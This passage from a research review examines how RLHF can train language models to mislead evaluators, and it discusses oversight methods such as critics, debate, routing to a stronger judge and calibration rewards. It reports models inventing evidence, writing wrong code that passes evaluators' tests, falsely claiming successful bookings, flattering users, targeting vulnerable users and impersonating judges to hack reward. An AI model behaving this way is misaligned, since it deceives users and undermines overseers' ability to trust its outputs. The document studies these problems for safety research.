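On the reading task, both the original and the trained models invented evidence, but the trained models' inventions were more convincing. One trained model made up statistics about open-access publishing, which the evaluator gave as a reason for agreeing. The original model also contradicted itself more, sometimes defending one answer for several sentences before switching to the other. Training made this sign of a wrong answer less common without making the answers more accurate.

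Compared with the original model's wrong programs, the trained policy's had fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through a program. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code had to rely on tests. The original model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but some of the trained policy's passed all three to five tests the evaluator wrote. The trained policy was also less likely to write code that might run past the end of a list, one of the first things people look for.

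Approval therefore rose while the code became less readable. The reward depended only on passing two tests, so training did nothing to keep the code readable, and it produced programs like C in the opening example.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. The same kind of detector was almost perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger, but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF model. So a detector that works on deliberate sabotage may miss errors that training has unintentionally made convincing.

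### How confident were the evaluators?

Evaluators rated each output as right or wrong with 100% or 75% confidence, or said they were unsure. After RLHF, readers accepted more wrong answers with 100% confidence. Programmers also accepted more wrong programs, but mainly with 75% confidence, perhaps because they knew the problems were hard.

These confidence figures are less reliable than the verdicts because of how the researchers paid people. Programmers could expect to earn most by claiming certainty, even when they were guessing, whereas a proper scoring rule would have paid them most, on average, for stating their true confidence. They received \$9 for a right verdict at 100% confidence, \$4 for a right verdict at 75%, \$2 for "unsure", \$2 for a wrong verdict at 75% and \$1 for a wrong verdict at 100%. A programmer who believed a verdict had a 60% chance of being right could therefore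 expect \$5.80 by claiming certainty, \$3.20 by claiming 75% and \$2 by answering "unsure".

The readers earned \$3 for a right verdict and \$1.50 for a wrong one, so they earned nothing extra for reporting their confidence carefully. Wen and colleagues warn against treating the reported confidence as true probabilities. Readers were paid the same way for both models, so the payments can't easily explain why confidence in wrong answers rose, but they make the level of that confidence hard to interpret.

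### A judge that never saw the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) challenge the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published on the blog track of the machine learning conference ICLR. They ran the original code, intending to build on it, and reproduced the main pattern with the general reward, which rose while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained policies gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. The original study's starting model already chose B for 88.5% of questions.

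Chandna and colleagues found two problems in the code. The first was that it cut the text to fit a limit of about 480 tokens, so the policy saw only the opening of each story. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one contained enough information to settle the question. GPT-4o answered no for 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples.

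The second was that neither reward model had access to any of the story. Each scored an argument from the question, the two answers and the argument itself. The policy usually couldn't determine the right answer, and the reward model couldn't check it, so the policy could raise its reward only by making its arguments sound more convincing.

Chandna and colleagues complain that the original paper mentions neither fact. An appendix lists the reward models' inputs, and the story is not among them. But the appendix also omits the story from the policy's inputs, even though the policy saw the beginning of it, so a reader could hardly have worked out the real setup from the list.

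### What the rerun changed

Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the general reward after making three changes:

1. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a newer model that can read much longer texts.
2. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model.
3. They had the policy reason before answering, and gave the reward model a new prompt that distinguished genuine quotations from invented ones.

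Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to about 50%. This suggests that a reward model trained on ordinary human preferences can push a policy towards correct answers when both models have the necessary information.

The rerun does not show which change made the difference. When Chandna and colleagues took the full story away again but kept the other two changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They had defined reward hacking as that fall. The missing story therefore explains most of the lack of improvement, but the new model or the new prompts stopped the decline. This conflicts with their statement that the two information problems were entirely responsible for the reward hacking.

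Their definition is also narrower than the original concern. A policy whose reward rises while its accuracy stays at chance may still be learning to write convincing arguments for wrong answers. Wen and colleagues found that approval rose while correctness barely changed, and a rerun without human judges can't rule that out.

The same applies to the run in which accuracy reached 72%, because the remaining wrong answers could have become more convincing. If the false positive rate had still risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, as it did in the original study, then for every 100 answers, people would have accepted about 24 wrong ones before training and 20 after it. They would have been misled less often overall, even though they would have been more likely to accept any given wrong answer.

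Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. Each run took about three days on eight expensive processors, and they had a small academic budget. They say that their evidence is partial and that they don't question the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

Chandna and colleagues have a weaker case against the programming result. The experiment cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But the reward came from running the programs, so the judge had the information it needed. Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if these limits explained most of the effect, and they did not retrain the programming model.

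### Was the flaw part of the design?

Wen and colleagues replied to the critique in a version that Chandna and colleagues posted on the forum LessWrong. They call their experiment a model organism, a deliberately simple system for studying a problem. They say they intended the reward models to be flawed but did not intend the policy to deceive people. They never prompted it to deceive, gave it deceptive examples to imitate or explicitly rewarded deception.

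Wen and colleagues defend withholding the story from the reward models as a realistic imitation of people who have no time to check long documents. The defense has some merit, because reading 5,000 tokens takes about a quarter of an hour at an ordinary speed and the human evaluators had three minutes. But three minutes is enough to look up a quotation, which the reward models could not do. In the earlier research that Wen and colleagues cite as a precedent, the judges who lacked the full text had other help, such as software that confirmed whether quotations were genuine.

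Wen and colleagues defend shortening the stories by arguing that popular training software often cuts long inputs and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. That may be so, but a developer who knew that this made most of the questions unanswerable would presumably choose different questions. The reply also fits poorly with the original paper, where they described their methods as standard and contrasted them with experiments that use rewards designed to be exploited. They now call intention a spectrum and accept that people may disagree about where to draw the line.

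The critique does not invalidate the human judgements. People who could read the story accepted far more wrong answers from the policy after it had trained against a judge that could not. Persuasive habits learned from a weak judge can therefore also work on a better-informed one. The programming result also holds for now, though it comes from only ten evaluators and one training setup.

These results don't show that typical RLHF has effects of this size. The reading experiments are most informative about questions that the policy can't answer and the reward model can't check. Developers would normally avoid such questions, but they may accidentally include more of them as they train models on harder problems.

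### Assertive wording hides errors

Other research examines what people overlook when they rate outputs. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers mark specific errors in model outputs and another group rate the same outputs' overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most, and by much more than factual errors or contradictions of the user's own text did.

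Those weights may partly reflect how easy each error is to see. Crowdworkers agreed with one another much more about refusals than about factual errors (0.94 against 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement). Confirming a fact takes more work than recognising a refusal. A reward model trained on such ratings would penalise visible faults more heavily than hidden ones. Some of the difference may also reflect a real preference, since an answer with one factual error can still be more useful than a refusal.

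Hosking and colleagues tested the effect of tone by using hidden instructions to make models write assertively or cautiously. They checked a sample of outputs themselves and compared their findings with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive text. They thought the cautious outputs contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, partly because the cautious outputs were shorter and made fewer claims.

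Complex language, by contrast, made little difference to how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported, although the researchers found fewer errors in the complex outputs. So the bias applies to only some features of style, which makes it hard to predict what a policy will exploit.

Ratings of assertiveness correlated with ratings of quality at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that causation could run either way, since people may also perceive good answers as more assertive. But in the effort model, assertive wording is a form of presentation that takes little effort, because a policy can add it to any answer without additional knowledge.

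It is less certain whether RLHF makes models more assertive. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which had gone through RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally highly. They call this preliminary because the models differed in other ways too. Two of the three researchers also worked for Cohere, whose model came out as the most "humble" in the comparison.

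### What readers can tell from an explanation

People may misjudge a model's answers even if the model hasn't been trained to persuade them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was right after reading its explanation. The questions covered academic subjects and trivia, and most participants were not experts. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible answers.

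They used AUC to measure how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Model and questions | Model's internal confidence | People reading the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
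| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' explanations thus left out useful information that the models had about their own reliability. On the multiple-choice questions, people also tended to overestimate how often the models were right. The size of the overestimate may differ in everyday use, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. The models got only 50% to 63% of the selected questions right.

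In a second experiment, the models wrote long explanations, short ones, or only a statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". People were most confident with long explanations and least confident with the bare statement. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, a difference too small to mean much.

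People were less confident in an answer when the model wrote that it was "not sure", and their judgements improved when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues estimated that improvement by selecting the relevant responses afterwards, rather than by testing a system that adjusted its wording as people used it. The result still suggests that part of the problem is how models word their answers. Training that rewards assertive wording would remove one of the few cues that readers use well.

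However, explanations don't always raise confidence. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) compared ways of helping people check factual claims. People who read a model's explanation were less confident in both their right and wrong verdicts than people who read retrieved passages. Even with help, people's average confidence in their wrong verdicts was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

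### Learning which users to mislead

Developers can also train a model on its own users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. This feedback costs almost nothing, but it usually reflects users' satisfaction, whereas paid raters may have instructions to check facts. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a model could learn from such training. Carroll is also one of the three critics of Wen's experiment, so he was objecting to its evidence, not to the general worry.

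The study used simulated users, played by language models, and started from Llama 3, a model that already had safety training. In each round, the policy talked to the users, received their ratings and trained on them. The researchers tried four settings:

- *Booking.* The policy tries to book something such as a flight for the user, but the booking tool fails. It learned to claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip.
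- *Therapy.* The user wants support for a harmful habit. The policy learned to encourage it.
- *Advice.* The user is undecided about trying something harmful. The policy learned to leave out the risks.
- *Politics.* The user asks a question that reveals an opinion. The policy learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion was.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The booking result closely resembles the earlier CUDA example, because the user can't see the failed attempt.

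In another version of the therapy setting, most users rewarded good advice and a small minority rewarded encouragement. Even when that minority was 2% of users, the policy learned to recognise them and behaved well with everyone else. A developer who read 100 random conversations would then expect to find two bad ones, and would have a 13% chance of finding none. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on tests for flattery and toxic language.

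This evidence is limited because the users were simulated. Another model wrote each user's background, and the vulnerable users had traits implying that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Real users may reveal such traits less clearly. Williams and colleagues admit that their advice setting is unrealistic, because users who took the harmful action always had a good experience afterwards. The experiments do show that this training method can produce a model that identifies and exploits a small group of vulnerable users, if such a group exists and its conversations reveal who belongs to it.

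### The GPT-4o update that users found too flattering

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, then withdrew the update after users complained that the model had become excessively flattering. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

A second statement, OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But its early assessment was that the new reward, together with changes involving the model's memory and newer data, weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The episode therefore doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings alone.

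Before the launch, some testers felt that the new model was slightly "off", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a report by the education company DeepLearning.AI. They were taking part in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", in which staff try out each model. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI describing these checks as a way to catch what automated tests and A/B tests might miss. (An A/B test gives two versions to different users and compares their reactions.) But nobody had told the testers to look for flattery, and OpenAI launched the model after automated tests found nothing wrong and users in the A/B tests liked it.

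The company saw approval rise among many users, while a few testers were uneasy. It followed the users' approval, which was easier to measure and act on, but the testers were closer to the truth.

The episode is weaker evidence that people end up confidently wrong. Many users recognised the flattery quickly, probably because it was crude and appeared in conversations on every subject. They could also discuss it in public, which an evaluator working alone with three minutes to judge a persuasive argument cannot do. If the update had flattered only the few users who wanted it, as the policies in the therapy simulation learned to do, there might have been no public complaint to act on.

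## What can be done with outputs that are hard to judge?

Penalizing outputs that the judge is uncertain about can discard some of the best answers, and it lets through errors that the judge finds convincing. Developers can instead consult a better judge, help the existing one, reward the model for stating its own doubts accurately, or train only on tasks that people judge well and rely on the model to apply what it learns to harder tasks.

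### Uncertainty as a reason to look again

In the museum example, the bland plan had a mean score of 1.0, and the unusual one had a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.0. Suppose the developer can ask a perfect judge for the unusual plan's true quality, and chooses that plan only if its quality is above 1.0. If its quality follows a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation, the chosen plan has an expected quality of 1.70. Choosing by the mean score gives 1.5, and using a penalty strong enough to select the bland plan gives 1.0.

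The judge's verdict is therefore worth 0.2 to a developer who would otherwise choose by the mean. If the standard deviation were 0.1, the verdict would almost never change the choice and would be worth almost nothing. A penalty for uncertainty lowers the scores of more uncertain outputs, even though checking them is more valuable.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, built a system that works this way. They trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters on 6,766 human comparisons. For each new pair of answers, the model predicts which is better and estimates how far the pair lies from its training data. The system uses these predictions for familiar pairs and sends the rest to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on RM-Bench, a test designed so that an answer's style often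 misleads the judge.

| Share of pairs sent to R1 | Most uncertain pairs sent | Random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| 10.7% | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| 26.7% | 76.6 | 73.5 |
| 44.1% | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| All | 88.1 | 88.1 |

Counting time instead of pairs makes the advantage smaller, because R1 took longer over the uncertain ones.

A better judge can make up for gaps in the reward model's data but can't settle a difference in taste between raters. The researchers therefore chose which pairs to send to the better judge using only their distance from the training data. A variance penalty usually doesn't distinguish gaps in the data from differences in taste.

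Routing cannot fix errors that the reward model makes confidently. On RM-Bench's hardest comparisons, the 44.1% setting raised accuracy from 44.9% to 65.3%, but R1 scored 78.9% when it judged every pair. The gap comes from pairs that the reward model judged without R1.

The benefit in training was also modest. Xu and colleagues trained a chat model with the combined judge and sent 18% of pairs to R1. Its win rate on a benchmark of difficult prompts was 29.8%, compared with 28.1% without R1 and 28.5% when they sent about as many randomly chosen pairs to R1.

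Developers can also use uncertainty earlier, in active learning, to decide which comparisons to collect labels for. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) starts from the observation that some pairs are more informative than others, and gives a guarantee on the number of labels its method needs. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) matched or beat the results of fixed datasets with as little as a sixth of the labels. Their two new methods look for pairs in which one answer is probably much better than the other, not simply for the closest contests, because earlier work found that pairs with a large gap in quality make good training data. Those pairs are presumably easy to judge, so using labels efficiently can bring back some selection for easy comparisons.

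The choice of rater also matters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes models that give each rater a reliability. If this number multiplies the difference in quality inside the $\sigma$ formula, and one answer is better by one point, a rater with a reliability of 2 prefers the better answer 88% of the time, and a rater with a reliability of 0.2 only 55% of the time. According to the review, many active methods rely on approximations that researchers have not fully studied for deep networks. Extra labels also don't help where every rater makes the same mistake.

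### Giving the judge a critic

When no better judge is available, a developer can try to make the existing one more accurate. Saunders and others (2022) and McAleese and others (2024) showed that model-written critiques help people find flaws in summaries and programs, although the critiques sometimes describe problems that don't exist. Khan and others (2024) found that debate between two models helped judges answer questions about a passage that only the debaters could read. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that the advantage shrinks when judges can read the passage too. This suggests that some of the gain came from the debaters' access to evidence.

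Elasky and colleagues let the judge, a weaker model, see everything. A strong model proposed a program or a solution to a logic puzzle, and a copy of it acted as critic and stated whether it agreed. The judge then decided whether the answer was right. For comparison, the same judge saw only the proposer's defence of its own answer. The researchers scored judges with macro-F1, which weights performance on right and wrong answers equally.

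The critic raised this index by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. In the three pairings where it helped, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected right ones about as often as before. A penalty for uncertainty can't do this, because it also lowers the scores of right answers that are in doubt.

In both failures, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge did much less checking of its own when it had a critic. For one of these judges, 67% to 82% of correct verdicts included its own check when there was no critic, but only 16% to 31% did when there was one. With only five pairings, it's hard to say which of the two problems matters more. Rebuttals added nothing in any pairing, so a single critique was as useful as a debate.

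### Training against a critic

A judge that does well on fixed answers may still fail once a policy trains against it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested a critic in this setting. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model learned to solve competition-style maths problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the debate runs, the policy also learned to play a critic who argues that the solution is wrong. The judge voted eight times on each solution. For example, if six votes were to accept it, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used known answers only to measure accuracy.

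Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The policy learned to insert commentary that impersonated the judge or a critic, and it did so in almost every solution well before training ended. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer and the policy kept its peak accuracy.

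That peak was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it and 77.3% when the reward came from known answers. The gain from the critic is small, but the stability may be more valuable, because a developer without known answers can't tell when to stop training.

In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote ever longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them. Instructions to be honest had little effect. Critics told to confirm correct solutions still learned to attack them, because only attacks earned reward.

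When the researchers weakened the judge, critics fabricated quotations and the judge often accepted them. Letting the solver reply made this judge more reliable, so rebuttals may help in training, even though they added nothing in Elasky's tests on fixed answers.

In one unsuccessful alternative, the researchers asked the policy, without a critic, to set out its solutions in numbered steps of limited length. Accuracy peaked lower than in the ordinary run without a critic and then fell rapidly. The researchers suspect that the format left the policy less capacity for the mathematics. The policy still exploited the judge, even though the layout looked easy to check.

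### When help makes judges worse

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied judges who may start with false beliefs. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known technologies and discoveries. Each judge chose a statement, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half the people already held a false general belief about the topic, while the models in this table had no assigned beliefs.

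| Judge | Correct before the debate (%) | Correct after the debate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

The people improved, but their final accuracy was only a little above the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by their confidence, worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. After a debate, 75% of judgements made with at least 85% confidence were right, compared with 61% of all judgements. Sonnet's decline could be due to chance (p = 0.068), but Gemma's is too large for that.

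A single adviser arguing for one side, right or wrong, did not help people and lowered Sonnet's accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6%. A more capable adviser can do more harm. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result.

Discussion among judges can also make their verdicts less accurate. Carro and colleagues gave copies of Sonnet true or false beliefs about a topic, formed panels of three, and required each panel to agree on a verdict after the debate. This lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, because judges in the minority tended to give in whether or not they were right. Larger panels of different models gained from discussion when they didn't have to agree.

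Models do not always gain less than people. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested judges on claims about COVID-19. With debate, model judges that imitated particular kinds of people reached 78.5% accuracy, while human judges reached 70.1%. Developers who plan to use a critic should probably test it with their own judge.

### Rewarding accurate doubt

Steyvers and colleagues found that a model's answers can leave out information the model has about its own reliability. Training could reward the model for stating that information, so that an overseer knows which answers need checking. The reward has to be a proper scoring rule, so that the model earns the highest average reward by reporting its true confidence.

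The Brier score is a simple example. If a policy states confidence $q$ in a claim, it pays $(1-q)^2$ if the claim is true and $q^2$ if it is false. When the claim is true with probability $p$, the average cost is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

Only the first term on the right depends on $q$, and it is zero when $q = p$. For a claim that is true 60% of the time, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 60% and 0.40 for stating 100%. The payments to Wen's programmers, by contrast, favoured claiming certainty.

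The Brier score alone would be a bad reward for a policy that also chooses its answers. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence costs nothing, while an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right costs 0.24. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, fix this by adding a point for correctness. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

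An answer with probability $p$ of being right averages $p - p(1-p) = p^2$ when its stated confidence is honest, so the policy does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. If a logarithmic penalty replaced the Brier score, the honest 60% answer would average −0.07, so the deliberately wrong one would again score higher.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs, so uncertainty was often justified.

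| Training reward | Accuracy, same task (%) | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, other tasks (%) | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |

Training the model to express doubt honestly reduced its accuracy very little here, and a version trained on maths gave a similar result. On unfamiliar tasks, however, the average error of 0.21 is still large, and the model sometimes expressed high confidence in contradictory answers. One variant, which first learned to imitate written analyses of uncertainty, was better calibrated on other tasks but answered only 43.8% of them correctly, compared with 52.5% for a model trained the ordinary way.

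Most answers express doubt in words instead of numbers. Wording is linguistically calibrated if it leads readers to the right degree of belief. Damani and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Stengel-Eskin and others that trains for something similar. One model answers, a second estimates how confident the answer sounds, and the first model's reward depends on that estimate.

Rewarding a policy for stating accurate confidence requires someone to find out whether its answer was right. If a fallible overseer judges this, the policy learns to predict the overseer's approval instead. Wen's evaluators accepted 47.9% of wrong programs after RLHF. A policy scored on their verdicts would do best to state about 48% confidence in a program it had correctly identified as wrong, unless it could predict which errors they would miss.

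Scoring rules can also improve the reward models that judge outputs. Hahami and colleagues recommend using the Brier score to fit these models to how strongly raters say they prefer one output over another, instead of only to which output they prefer.

### Learning from easier tasks

Developers can also train the policy only on tasks that overseers can judge reliably, and hope that what it learns also improves its work on harder tasks.

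Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested this on science, maths and trivia questions. They sorted the questions by measures such as school grade and number of reasoning steps, as stand-ins for how hard people find it to label answers correctly. They then compared a model's accuracy on hard questions after easy training, after hard training and with no training:

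$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{none}}{\text{hard} - \text{none}}$$

If a model's accuracy on hard questions is 50% with no training, 58% after training on easy examples and 60% after training on hard ones, the easy examples have recovered 80% of the gain from the hard ones. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, easy examples usually recovered between 70% and 100% of that gain, even when the training was only eight or ten examples in the prompt. On college questions, recovery fell from 74% with eighth-grade examples to 57% with third-grade ones, where the gap in difficulty was larger.

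Training on easy examples can even work better than training on hard ones. On college questions, it gave higher accuracy when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. This is a reason to select *tasks* that are easy to judge, which needn't push the model towards answers that merely look right.

Later evidence is less encouraging. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ranked questions by difficulty, using the answers of thousands of language models. They divided each of six benchmarks into ten difficulty levels and fine-tuned models on one level at a time. Training mostly helped on questions of similar difficulty. On much easier or much harder questions, models sometimes did worse than before training.

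The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Kordi's measure of difficulty is largely unrelated to the human measures, so the levels hardest for models contain many questions that people find easy. The studies also compare results differently. Hase and colleagues measured the gain from easy training as a share of the gain from hard training, and that share can be large even when both gains are small. The training method may also matter, since Kordi's models learned only by supervised fine-tuning, or imitating given answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) finds that training on simple instances of a task helped on more complex ones with every method tested except plain supervised fine-tuning.

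*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) trains an evaluator on easy tasks and then uses it to rank or reward answers to hard ones. According to Kordi and colleagues' summary, it found that reward models can generalise to harder problems even where fine-tuned policies may not. But the policy then trains against an evaluator outside the range where anyone has tested it, and FuturixAI's judge became overconfident on hard problems.

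Tests on easy tasks also cannot distinguish a policy that aims for correct answers from one that aims for approval, because both earn the same reward when overseers are always right. The two differ only on tasks that overseers misjudge. Hase and colleagues needed correct labels to measure success, so they could not test questions that nobody can reliably answer.

### The options compared

| Method | What it needs | What it preserves | Where researchers have tested it |
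|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for uncertainty | An uncertainty estimate that tracks real errors | Good outputs that the reward model scores reliably | Summaries, film reviews, maths, chat |
| Checkability training | Known answers and a weaker verifier | People's ability to spot errors, at some cost in accuracy | Mainly grade-school maths |
| Routing and active querying | A better judge, and doubt where the first judge errs | Good outputs that the reward model is unsure about | Reward-model benchmarks, chat |
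| Critics and debate | A critic better than the judge, and a judge that checks its claims | Right answers that a judge can confirm with help | Maths, programs, puzzles, factual claims |
| Scoring stated confidence | Reliable knowledge of which answers were right | Accuracy, along with warnings about doubtful answers | Factual questions, maths |
| Training on easier tasks | Reliable verdicts on related tasks, and skills that carry over | Hard answers that a weak judge would wrongly mark down | School and college questions, maths, planning |
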